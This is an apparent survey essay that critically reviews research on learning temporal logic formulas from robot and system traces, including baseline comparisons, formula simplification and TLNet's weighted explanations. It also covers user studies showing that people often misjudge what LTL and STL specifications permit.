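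The main experiment is about a heating and cooling system with three propositions: the room is hot (hot), someone is in it (Occ), and the air conditioning is on (AC). The true rule is G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), which means that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. Fahim and colleagues generated traces from this rule, corrupted one proposition within a range of steps, and set k = 1 and κ = 0.25.

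They compared their learner with two baselines: Gaglione and colleagues' MaxSAT learner, and the same learner given a hint from the user that the formula must mention AC and Occ.

| What was corrupted | MaxSAT | MaxSAT with hint | Fahim and colleagues' learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, steps 3–4 | ¬hot U X hot (4.4 s) | G(AC → F Occ) (2.3 s) | G(AC → Occ) (16.7 s) |
| hot, steps 1–4 | F AC ∧ ¬AC (8.2 s) | G(AC → Occ) (0.86 s) | G(AC → Occ) (27.2 s) |
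| Occ, steps 2–3 | X hot (0.09 s) | AC → G Occ (0.8 s) | G(AC → Occ) (6.5 s) |
| Occ, steps 3–4 | F AC ∧ ¬AC (4.4 s) | (F AC) U Occ (0.84 s) | ((F Occ U AC) → AC) → G AC (73.1 s) |

G(AC → Occ) means that the air conditioning is on only while someone is in the room. This would be a sensible way to save energy, but the true rule specifies when the air conditioning must be on. The learned formula reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature and the one-step delay. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge the reversal but still judge their learner's formulas to be closer to the intended behaviour than the baselines' formulas.

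Two short runs show the effect of the reversal. In {hot, Occ}{AC}, someone enters a hot room and leaves just as the air conditioning comes on. The true rule accepts this run, but G(AC → Occ) rejects it. In the other run, the room stays hot and occupied and the air conditioning never comes on. The true rule forbids this, but G(AC → Occ) accepts it.

The only formulas in the table that reject that second run are F AC ∧ ¬AC, from the baseline without a hint, and the complicated formula in the last row. With the usual operator precedence, the last formula means that the air conditioning either stays on throughout, or is off at first and comes on later, with someone in the room just before it comes on or at some point after that. This is close to F AC ∧ ¬AC with an occupancy condition added, and it took 73 seconds to find instead of 4.4. Both formulas also reject a run in which a cool, empty room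 never needs cooling.

The comparison with the hinted baseline is much closer than Fahim and colleagues suggest. For the corrupted hot values, the two learners returned the same formula, and the baseline was about 30 times faster. For the corrupted AC values, the baseline's G(AC → F Occ) is looser than G(AC → Occ), so it rejects fewer correct runs but also accepts more incorrect ones. Fahim and colleagues prefer the stricter formula because it prevents the system from cooling a room before anyone arrives, but the true rule doesn't prohibit that. The argument for their formula is stronger for the corrupted Occ values in steps 2–3, because it applies throughout the run, while the baseline's AC → G Occ applies only if the air conditioning is on at the start.

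Much of the improvement over the plain MaxSAT learner seems to come from the hint. It guaranteed that AC and Occ would appear in the formula but didn't include hot, which is missing from all eight formulas in the last two columns.

The method's leeway may also explain why a reversed rule fits so easily. As defined, with k = 1, the learner can count a good trace as satisfying G(AC → Occ) even if the air conditioning is on in an empty room at one step. It can count a bad trace as violating the formula unless the room is occupied and the air conditioning is off at every step, because any other trace needs at most one change to violate it. It may also misclassify a quarter of the traces. Few samples could then rule the formula out, so allowing for corrupted steps makes it harder to eliminate formulas that fit by coincidence.

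Fahim and colleagues also tested six common patterns and report that their learner recovered part of the temporal structure in five. But two of the six learned formulas contain no temporal operator (¬x₀ for the rule G ¬x₀, and x₀ for F x₀), and none of the six is equivalent to the rule it was meant to recover.

The hinted baseline's formula is equivalent to theirs in four of the six cases, and identical in three of those. In the fourth, the baseline returned (x₀ → x₁) U x₁ and their learner returned the more readable ¬x₀ U x₁. These are equivalent because x₁ is false at every step before it first becomes true, so x₀ → x₁ holds at those steps exactly when x₀ is false.

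For the rule G(x₁ → G x₀), their learner returned G(x₁ → x₀) and the baseline returned x₁ → G x₀. Both formulas accept every correct run, and each catches some violations that the other misses. Overall, the results show an improvement over a baseline without a hint, but they don't establish one over the baseline with a hint. Fahim and colleagues call their findings preliminary and plan to measure the distance between learned and true formulas.

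### Warning signs

- The formula keeps growing as traces arrive, or it has nearly as many alternatives as there are good traces.
- It concerns only the first step or two, although the task goes on for longer.
- A system that does nothing satisfies it.
- Leaving out a single trace makes the formula much smaller. That trace may have a wrong label or a corrupted step.
- The traces that the formula misclassifies have something in common. They may be a real kind of failure, or the log may lack a proposition that would explain them.
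- A small change to κ or k produces a formula with a different meaning.
- All the traces, including the held-out ones, start in the same state or come from the same layout.
- The held-out traces rarely contain the situation that the rule is about, such as a hot, occupied room.

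## Making learned formulas shorter and clearer

A formula that captures the right rule can still be hard to read. Most papers on learning temporal logic describe their formulas as interpretable, but few define the word. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) conclude from the literature that authors usually mean that the numbers in the formula have known meanings, unlike most weights in a neural network. Sometimes authors also mean that the formula is not too large or complex, by a standard they don't state.

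Some papers give a measure of interpretability. Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language*, use formula size. Aasi and colleagues count operators. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* also limits nesting depth, the number of temporal operators inside one another, so F(p ∧ F d) has depth two. The paper describes formulas deeper than three as hard to interpret, and its experiments allow a depth of at most two.

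These measures are proxies that software can compute without anyone reading the formula. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed that formal specifications are interpretable. Three cited social-science research in support, and none involved anyone except the authors in interpreting a formula.

### A formula that meets the usual standard

Siu and colleagues reproduce a formula from an earlier paper by Aasi's group, *Inferring Temporal Logic Properties from Data using Boosted Decision Trees* (2021). It has the form (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where

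- φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69);
- φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31);
- φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54).

The data come from a simulated car that drives uphill towards a crossing. A car ahead in the next lane blocks its view, so it has to infer from that car's movements whether a pedestrian is crossing. Each recording has 500 steps. The variable y is the distance between the cars along the road, z is their difference in height, and v_y is how much faster the rear car is going. The formula should be true when there is a pedestrian.

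Every symbol in this formula has a meaning, the formula contains only three short tests, and no temporal operator is nested inside another. In English, if the height difference stays below 1.69 metres from step 470 to step 491, the rear car must be at least 3.31 metres per second faster throughout steps 473 to 490. Otherwise, the distance must fall below 10.54 metres at some point from step 473 to step 491.

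The formula's connection to a pedestrian is still hard to see. On a constant slope, the height difference is just another measure of distance, so the first and third tests both check whether the cars are close. A reader would need to know the slope to work out which combinations can occur, and where the recordings start to make sense of the step numbers. The three intervals also differ by only a few steps, and the formula doesn't show whether those differences matter.

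### Size penalties and rewriting

For the same scenario, Aasi and colleagues' later method, which merges tests and prefers trees with fewer operators, found

F[370,485](y ≤ 14.01 ∧ v_y > 7.45).

This means that at some point the cars are within 14.01 metres of each other while the rear car is more than 7.45 metres per second faster. Aasi and colleagues call their formulas easy to understand, and they explain this one by saying that the other car has stopped for a pedestrian. But that explanation depends on knowing the scenario, because a car that had broken down at the crossing could also satisfy the formula.

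With four trees, their method made no errors on the 300 test recordings, while plain decision trees got three wrong (1%). Their method took about 25 minutes, compared with eight seconds for the plain trees. The plain trees' formula, F[474,499](z < 1.2) ∧ F[0,499](v_y > 8.97), has only one more operator than their method's formula. Siu and colleagues write that this work was the only explicit attempt they found to make learned formulas more interpretable, and that it offers no evidence that the shorter formulas help readers.

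Another approach is to replace a formula with a shorter equivalent. For example, F F p means the same as F p, and F G F p means the same as G F p. PriTL, the tool from the paper on probabilistic specifications, applies such rules during the search and discards any formula they can simplify. This also saves time. In one experiment, these rules and other shortcuts reduced the number of formulas to test from 7,314 to 476.

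Whether a rewrite is valid can depend on whether traces are finite or infinite. For example, G X p and X G p are equivalent on infinite traces but not on finite ones, because of how X behaves at the last step. The clearest version of a formula isn't always the shortest. The formula about the two cars is equivalent to (φ₁ → φ₂) ∧ (¬φ₁ → φ₃), which is no shorter but has the "if … otherwise" structure of the English version.

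### Operators for common patterns

Roy, Fisman and Neider shorten formulas by using the Property Specification Language (PSL), an industrial standard that extends LTL with regular expressions, which describe patterns in a sequence. The expression p ∘ q matches a step where p is true followed by a step where q is true, and a star allows any number of repetitions. PSL also has a "triggers" operator, ↦. The formula ρ ↦ φ is true if φ holds at the last step of every initial part of the run that matches the regular expression ρ.

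For example, (p ∘ q) ↦ X q means that if p is true at the first step and q at the second, q is also true at the third. In LTL this is (p ∧ X q) → X X q. The PSL formula is only slightly smaller, with five distinct parts to the LTL formula's six. The LTL formula is equivalent to p → X(q → X q), which follows the order of events and may be just as easy to read.

The advantage is greater for rules that involve counting. LTL can't express "p is true at every second step", but PSL can, with (true ∘ true)* ↦ p. Another example is (p ∘ p)* ↦ X p. It accepts a run in which p is true for 2n + 1 steps, false for one step and then true for ever, and it rejects a run in which p becomes false after 2n steps. Any LTL formula that separates these two runs has a size of at least 2n. (The paper's statement of this result swaps the two runs.)

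Roy and colleagues compared their PSL learner with an LTL learner on 1,217 samples based on common LTL formulas and 390 based on PSL formulas. The PSL learner found a smaller formula for 52 samples. On the PSL samples, it used operators outside LTL in 68 cases and recovered the original formula in 40 of them, but timed out on 56%. The researchers call regular expressions easy to understand but didn't test this on readers, who would have to learn the extra symbols first.

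### Translation into English

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) lists among the advantages of temporal logic that it can be translated succinctly into natural language. Siu and colleagues note that authors usually write these translations by hand for their papers. A literal translation keeps every threshold and interval, so it is often longer than the formula. A freer one can leave out a condition or add something that isn't in the formula, such as the stopped car. Even specialists' translations sometimes contradict the formula, as with the coffee robot and the simulated kitchen.

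Software that replaces each symbol with a fixed phrase avoids these slips, but the reader still has to work out what the combined phrases allow. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, participants preferred English text, although neither the format nor the formula's complexity significantly affected their accuracy.

### Explaining a trained policy

Readable formulas would be especially useful for robots that learn their own behaviour, because the policy that chooses a robot's actions is often a neural network that people can't read directly. Researchers can record runs of the policy and learn a formula that separates them from other runs. The formula then summarizes what the policy does.

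Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, give each condition in the formula a weight that indicates its importance. Their tool, TLNet, starts with one large formula instead of going through a list of candidates. The formula has the form F(…) ∧ G(…), where the F part describes the task and the G part describes the constraints. Each part joins conditions into groups with "or", then joins the groups with "and". With eight basic conditions and their negations, the formula has 256 weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the robustness positive for the policy's runs and negative for the other runs.

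TLNet uses three further steps to shorten the formula:

- Before training, it removes conditions that behave similarly in both sets of runs. It compares how often each condition is true throughout a run, for part of it, or never.
- During training, penalties discourage it from using the same condition in both the F part and the G part, or in several groups.
- After training, it removes the smallest weight and trains again. It repeats this up to 34 times, or until one part has only one condition left.

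In one test scenario, leaving out the last step reduced accuracy from 95% to 78%.

Yuasa and colleagues propose three measures of how good an explanation is. They calculate each one separately for the F part and the G part, give a missing part a score of zero, and take the average.

- Conciseness is 1/m, where m is the number of conditions in the part.
- Consistency measures agreement between repeated training runs. It is the share of runs that produce the most common version of the part, divided by the number of different versions. If seven of ten runs produce one version and three produce another, the score is 0.7/2 = 0.35.
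- Strictness is 1/(P − C + D), where P is the number of conditions that could appear, C is the number of "ands" and D is the number of "ors".

An extra "and" therefore raises strictness but lowers conciseness. Strictness depends only on the connectives, so F p and G p get the same score even though G p rules out far more.

The researchers tested TLNet on simulated policies for three tasks. In the first, capture the flag, an agent plays against an opponent with fixed tactics. In the second, a robot arm pushes a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. In the third, a robot car has to reach a goal without letting a chaser catch it. For each policy, they recorded 500 of its runs and 500 runs of random actions, and trained TLNet ten times. In the table, "flag" means the agent has reached the opponent's flag, and "threat" means the opponent is at the agent's own flag.

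| Task | Most frequent formula | Frequency | Conciseness | Consistency | Strictness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, attacking opponent | F flag ∧ G(0.30 flag ∨ 0.70 ¬threat) | 60% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 95% |
| Capture the flag, mixed tactics | F flag ∧ G(0.44 flag ∨ 0.56 ¬threat) | 60% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 87% |
| Push the block | F(block at target) ∧ G(0.41 grip at block ∨ 0.59 block at target) | 100% | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 99% |
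| Reach the goal | F(at goal) ∧ G ¬caught | 70% | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 97% |

The published conciseness scores don't match the definition. The block-pushing formula has one condition in the F part and two in the G part, so its score should be (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. The published score is 0.42, which fits an average of 1/(m + 1) over the two parts, where m is the number of conditions in each part.

In all seven scenarios, TLNet scored higher on conciseness and consistency than the other neural methods, with similar accuracy. A decision-tree learner scored higher than TLNet on consistency in four of the seven. It returned the same formula in all ten runs of every scenario, but its consistency score was only 0.5 when that formula lacked the F part or the G part.

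Yuasa and colleagues argue that the weights reveal differences between policies. "No threat" has a weight of 0.70 against the attacking opponent and 0.56 against the one with mixed tactics, which they attribute to a more defensive policy in the first case. When they changed only the reward for defeating the attacking opponent, which they argue shouldn't affect the best policy, the weight barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. But "flag" appears in the G part only because TLNet gives the two parts equal weight, so the network has to express the priority of capturing the flag there. A reader who doesn't know this could mistake the "flag" term for a rule the policy follows.

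The word "always" can also mislead. For the block-pushing task, one of the other neural methods returned G(block at target), meaning the block is always at the target, in every run, with an accuracy of 97%. Yuasa and colleagues point out that the policy can't satisfy this formula, because pushing the block takes time. The high accuracy probably comes from the weighted average that these networks use in place of the minimum. Li and colleagues showed that this average can change whether a signal counts as satisfying a formula. Suppose a condition holds with a margin of 0.8 at 90% of the steps and fails by 0.3 at the rest. With the researchers' settings, "always" then has a robustness of about 0.25, so the network counts it as satisfied. The accuracy figures are based on this weighted average, and the formula may be less accurate when read literally.

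Yuasa and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the explanations help people. They list user studies as future work.

### Formulas with probabilities

When a robot's actions have uncertain results, the same policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next. PriTL therefore learns formulas that include probabilities. For example, P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] means that the robot has at least a 0.9 probability of getting coffee and then reaching the office. PriTL takes a set of policies, which the paper calls strategies, that someone has sorted into desirable and undesirable. It represents each policy as a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of every move from every state.

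PriTL generates LTL formulas in order of size and, for each formula, calculates the probability that each strategy satisfies it. If the lowest probability among the desirable strategies exceeds the highest among the undesirable ones by more than 0.05, PriTL returns the formula with a probability threshold halfway between the two. It can also join several probabilistic formulas with "and" or "or".

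The main test used a simulated frozen lake, a grid of 64 squares with two camps (a and b) and several holes (h). The ice is so slippery that the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The researchers trained ten strategies on a correct task and ten on less demanding ones.

| Correct task | Less demanding task or tasks | Learned formula | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a | P>0.76[G ¬h] | 1.8 s |
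| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a; G ¬h | P>0.76[¬h U a] | 3.4 s |
| F G a ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h | P>0.49[F G a] and P>0.49[G F a], as alternatives | 4.9 s |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h; F b ∧ G ¬h | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 s |

These formulas are short, but they are easy to misread as descriptions of the desirable strategies. The first requires the agent to avoid the holes but leaves out the camp, because both groups of strategies were trained to reach the camp. An agent that found a safe square and stayed there would satisfy the formula.

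The threshold of 0.76 is the halfway point between the probabilities for the desirable strategies and the best undesirable one, not a success rate. The desirable strategies completed their task with a probability above 0.99, so the best undesirable strategy must have avoided the holes a little over half the time.

In another test, the task was to visit camp a and then camp b, and the undesirable strategies were less reliable attempts at the same task. With ten strategies, PriTL returned a formula about reaching b. With more, it returned P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b], which the researchers call more precise. This formula separates the desirable strategies from the undesirable ones, but it still doesn't mention the order, so used as a specification, it would accept a strategy that visits the camps in the wrong order. The researchers didn't test how readers interpret the formulas.

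### Beyond the recorded runs

TLNet's formulas also depend on the random actions it compares the policy with. If random actions rarely break a rule, the rule does little to distinguish the policy from them. For example, if the policy never touches an obstacle and random actions touch it in fewer than about one run in eight, the two sets of runs are too similar by the filter's measure. TLNet then removes the condition before training, even if avoiding the obstacle is essential to the policy.

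TLNet's block-pushing formula leaves out the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues suspect this is because the arm seldom touched it in the recorded runs. But the decision-tree learner returned what appears to be exactly the missing rule, with 99% accuracy. That rule could separate the runs so well only if random actions brought the arm to the obstacle in nearly every run, so the reason for the omission remains unclear.

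A formula that fits all the recorded runs may still not describe the policy in other situations. Yuasa and colleagues held back a fifth of the runs for testing, and about 100 of these came from the policy. If all 100 satisfied a formula taken literally, Roy and Huang's bound would still apply only to new runs with the same kinds of starting position and opponent. An agent that has learned to guard its flag against an attacker may behave quite differently when the opponent does not attack, and a reader could not tell this from a formula learned from games against attackers.

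PriTL avoids sampling error because it calculates probabilities from a model of everything the strategy can do in its environment. It can also show that no suitable formula exists within its limits. For two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets, with at least twelve secrets on each side, it found that no single probabilistic formula up to size six and depth two separated them by more than 0.05. These results depend on the model, however. If the real ice is more slippery than the simulated ice, a strategy that satisfies P>0.76[G ¬h] in the model may fall into a hole much more often than the model predicts.

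## Whether people can tell what a formula allows

Verification can't reveal that a specification is wrong, so someone has to validate it. That person needs to know which runs the formula allows, including runs that nobody has recorded. This is the main practical argument for readable specifications. In support of it, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes Nancy Leveson's observation that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

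People still need to read the formula even when a machine checks the system against it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, point out that a system and its formula can contain the same mistake, and then no counterexample will reveal it. People also now ask language models to write formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether such a formula has the intended meaning without expertise in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems.

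So someone has to understand the formula, but that doesn't mean anyone can. Greenman and colleagues began their research after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although the audience knew some LTL.

### Judging every plan a formula permits

In 2023 Siu and colleagues tested whether people can validate STL specifications. Their 62 participants came from the general public and from formal methods research groups. The task was based on capture the flag on a grid, where the blue team had to avoid the red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. Some scenarios had no red agents, and in the others the red agents never moved.

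Participants saw a starting position and a specification for blue's plans. They chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

For example, suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and to avoid red during those steps. A winning plan that meets these requirements is easy to imagine, but the specification also allows blue to stand on the flag for the rest of the game, or to run into a red agent at step 21, so the third answer is correct.

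Each person was introduced to the rules and notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. They were paid extra for correct answers. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would score about 50%.

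Participants gave an average of 13.6 correct answers out of 30, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If everyone had been equally able, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of less than 3, so some participants must have been much better at the task than others.

### A bias towards approval

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed blue to lose, and the second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people find negative information harder to process, and that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one.

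Stopping the check after finding one winning plan would explain the pattern well. A specification is valid only if every plan it permits wins, so one winning plan is little evidence that it is valid. Someone who approves specifications on that basis will correctly approve every valid one, but will also approve every invalid one that permits a win.

In validation, wrongly approving a formula is usually more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, but overall accuracy can hide wrong approvals. If nine out of ten formulas are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches no errors.

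Other experiments give mixed evidence for the bias. Siu and colleagues report that earlier research found it among people validating specifications in Z, another formal language. They also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants judged whether single traces satisfied LTL formulas. Correct judgements significantly outnumbered incorrect ones except in one round of the study, and there only for traces that violated the formula. However, a common misunderstanding of "until" makes people accept traces they should reject, so the exception may come from that misunderstanding instead of a general tendency to approve. A later experiment on STL by Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the specification was valid.

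### Format, complexity and expertise

Neither the complexity of a specification nor its format (a formula, indented English text or a decision tree) significantly affected accuracy. With more than 1,800 judgements, a large effect of format would probably have shown up. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't explain most of the errors, because the English version didn't use them. Several participants still wrote that spelling out what the symbols meant helped.

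The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols and had two to four levels of nesting. There was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex ones, and Siu and colleagues think stronger factors may have masked an effect of complexity. Their specifications were also simple compared with those a real mobile robot would need, so the result doesn't show that size is unimportant. But it gives little support to papers that treat small formulas as understandable.

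People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, so familiarity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in people's ranks. The 13 participants who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

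Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference in confidence among experts. But if the result holds, a team couldn't rely on an expert's confidence to decide which formulas need rechecking. Siu and colleagues add that people in this field often work with specifications without practice in validating them by hand.

### Making people construct examples

Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, tried to improve on these results by making participants work out what a specification permits. The 55 participants judged specifications for a simpler game, in which blue must reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red agent. The red agents again stayed still. Each person judged ten specifications and could answer only valid or invalid. The formulas were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols, but used only F and G as temporal operators.

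A control group just gave its answers. Before answering "valid", the other two groups had to construct three runs that satisfied the specification and won; before answering "invalid", they had to construct one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these two groups, software checked every run against the specification and rejected those that broke it.

| Group | People analysed | Accuracy | Average time |
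|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Constructed runs, no feedback | 15 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Constructed runs, with feedback | 15 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The table leaves out four people who took part while thinking aloud and eight who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Each group did significantly better than the 50% expected from random guessing, but the groups did not differ significantly from one another.

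For the test of that difference, the paper reports an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, of 0.0804 and a p-value of 0.453. An F of 0.0804 would give a p-value of about 0.92, whereas 0.804 would give about 0.45, so the reported F probably has an extra zero. The conclusion is the same with either number.

Constructing runs may still help. With groups of this size and a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true gain of ten points. An 80% chance would have required more than 35 people in each group. The five-point gap between the control group and the group with feedback is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16.

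The exclusions may also have hidden a benefit of feedback. Four of the 17 people in the control group gave up, compared with one of the 16 who received feedback. If those who gave up would have scored badly, removing them raised the control group's average more than the feedback group's. The scoring also worked against the feedback group, because participants who couldn't construct a suitable run could guess, and the researchers marked all such guesses wrong. This affected only eight of the group's 160 answers, so it can't have made much difference.

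The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments doesn't show that people improved. The first experiment offered three answers and the second offered two, so random guessing would score 33% in the first and 50% in the second. In the first experiment, someone who recognised an invalid specification but chose the wrong reason got no credit. The game, the formulas and the number of questions also differed, and the second analysis left out people who gave up.

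The runs that participants constructed are perhaps more informative than their scores. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification, although participants were supposed to construct runs that satisfied it. Some runs were off by a single time step, and others ignored part of the formula. In the group with feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 runs (21%).

People who constructed runs correctly didn't always answer correctly. When the specification was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have provided runs that satisfied it. When it was invalid, satisfying runs more often accompanied wrong answers. A participant could understand the formula well enough to construct three winning runs that it permitted, then approve it even though it also permitted losing, which winning runs can't reveal. One participant took a better approach by imagining that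 the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would let it.

### Common misreadings of LTL

Greenman and colleagues used smaller tasks to find where readers go wrong. Over two years they ran four rounds of surveys, three with students on an applied logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers who had used LTL before. They used the first round to find promising questions. In the other three, participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether single traces satisfied formulas. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

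The researchers sorted the wrong answers into types. The table gives examples of the main ones.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding an "always" | Reading red → X X X red as a rule for every time the red light is on. It applies only at the first step. |
| Weakening "until" | Thinking that red U blue allows red to stay on for ever without blue. Blue has to come on at some point. |
| Making "until" exclusive | Thinking that red U blue requires red to go off when blue comes on. Both may be on. |
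| Choosing the wrong step | Writing red ∧ blue for "red and then blue", which should be red ∧ X blue. |
| Forgetting the steps before an event | Writing F(red ∧ X G ¬red) for "red is on in exactly one state". |

The last error is easy to make because the formula sounds right when read as "at some point red is on, and after that it is never on again." In one example trace, red is on only at steps 1 and 3.

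| Formula | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | false | true | false | true | false |
| X G ¬red | false | false | false | true | true |
| red ∧ X G ¬red | false | false | false | true | false |
| F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | true | true | true | true | false |

The bottom row is true at step 0, so the formula accepts a trace in which red is on twice. It restricts only what happens after the last red step. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also requires red to be off before that step. Two formal methods researchers and fifteen students made this mistake. They seem to have assumed that F refers to the first step at which red is on.

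When participants wrote formulas, 47% of the students' answers and 28% of the researchers' were wrong. When they translated formulas into English, the error rates were 23–24% for students and 15% for researchers. Reading formulas matters more than writing them when the formulas are learned, because software writes them. But a correct translation doesn't prove that the reader understood the formula. Someone can translate red U blue as "red is on until blue is on" and still be wrong about whether blue has to come on.

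Adding an "always" is a particular problem with learned formulas, because small ones often concern only the first step of a run. A reader who adds it will mistake a coincidence for a sensible general rule. In the researchers' round, four of the five errors of this type involved the formula red → X X X red.

Only a few other experiments have studied how people read temporal logic. Greenman and colleagues know of two, which compared languages and revealed less about why people struggle with LTL. One, by Czepa and Zdun, compared LTL with Dwyer and colleagues' specification patterns and with a language for processing streams of events.

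### Finite traces and single judgements

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later extended this research to LTLf in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, using 119 survey responses from students and researchers. The table shows the share of wrong answers for three kinds of question.

| Group | Responses | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
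|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a research symposium on LTLf, and possibly colleagues | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The first three groups answered questions about finite traces, and the embedded-systems students about infinite ones. The groups also received different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But in every group, people judged traces most accurately and wrote formulas least accurately. The symposium result is striking because many attendees were specialists, though some answered in a hurry between talks.

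Some misreadings are specific to finite traces. When asked what red ∧ ¬X blue means, some people answered that red must be on in the first state and blue must be off in the second. But a one-state trace with red on also satisfies the formula, because X blue is false when there is no next state.

The formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) is harder. The only finite traces that satisfy it are those in which red never comes on, because whenever red is on, it must be on again two steps later, and a finite trace ends before this can continue forever. The formula seems to describe a light that flashes on and off, and one respondent described it that way, adding that the trace must have at least three states. Seven responses contained an error of this kind, one of them from the symposium.

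These results suggest that people can often tell whether a formula allows a given trace. Validating a formula is harder because the reader also has to think of traces that the formula might get wrong. A reader who judges every trace correctly could still approve a bad formula if they don't think of a trace that reveals the error.

Software can choose the traces for people to judge. In Prasad, Austen and colleagues' *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, participants accepted or rejected traces that a program had chosen to tell several candidate formulas apart. Novices who did this matched people with training in LTL. In *Eventually, Understanding*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), people with essentially no knowledge of LTL judged a median of 8 traces when there were three candidate formulas, 10 when there were seven and 13 when there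 were nine. These participants were showing which behaviour they wanted, so the experiment is evidence that people can judge examples, but it doesn't show that they could have validated the formulas by reading them.

### Whether practice helps

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users of an online tutor had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. The most common errors, 29% of the wrong answers, were about "always." The tutor builds its wrong options from known misconceptions and adapts its questions to each learner's mistakes, so these figures don't estimate how often readers in general make mistakes. The paper doesn't compare users with people who learned another way, so it can't show whether the tutor improves understanding.

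The full title of Bisping, Loch and colleagues' *Tempus fugit* (2026) makes the most optimistic recent claim, that anyone can understand temporal logic "if they have to save the realm". The paper describes a browser game in which the player is a magician. Each spell has a temporal logic formula as its condition, and the player switches runes on and off over several turns to make the formula true. The first formulas have no temporal operators, later ones refer to the past, and those after that refer to the future.

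Bisping and colleagues didn't evaluate how well players learn. They write that a study "might be worthwhile" but also call the game "its own test", since anyone who finishes it must have learned some temporal logic. Even if that is true, it doesn't cover players who give up, and the design lets players get by without understanding every card. Players also have to make a formula true on one growing trace, which is closer to judging single traces than to finding everything a specification permits. None of the cards currently uses "until", one of the operators that LTL readers most often misunderstand.

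### The claims in the literature

Siu and colleagues searched a database of scientific papers for "temporal logic" together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". They found 25 papers that call formal specifications interpretable, none of which tested this claim on outside readers. Three of the papers cited social-science research, but none built the findings into its algorithm.

Searching one database for these words will miss some papers, including studies of readers that use other terms. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the search targeted papers that make the claim. Hurley and colleagues name six papers with the same gap, among them Camacho and McIlraith's work on LTL and Chou and colleagues' work on robot arms. They compare calling a method interpretable without evidence to calling it accurate without reporting its accuracy.

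### What defenders can reply

Both STL experiments used artificial games on grids. The participants had only just learned the rules, while an engineer who reads a specification for a familiar machine knows which failures to worry about. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. But the games also had a precise definition of success, whereas real users often can't state exactly what they want. Familiarity can also mislead people, as in the experiments with Z, where trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to things in the real world.

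Most of the participants were also novices. Siu and colleagues had 13 people who knew formal methods well, and Hurley and colleagues had seven, so we can't conclude much about specialists from either experiment. In the research on Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Specialists may well become good validators with practice, but that would support a narrower claim than the usual one that formulas let ordinary users check what a robot has learned. Expertise also doesn't prevent mistakes, since LTL researchers made errors even on very short formulas.

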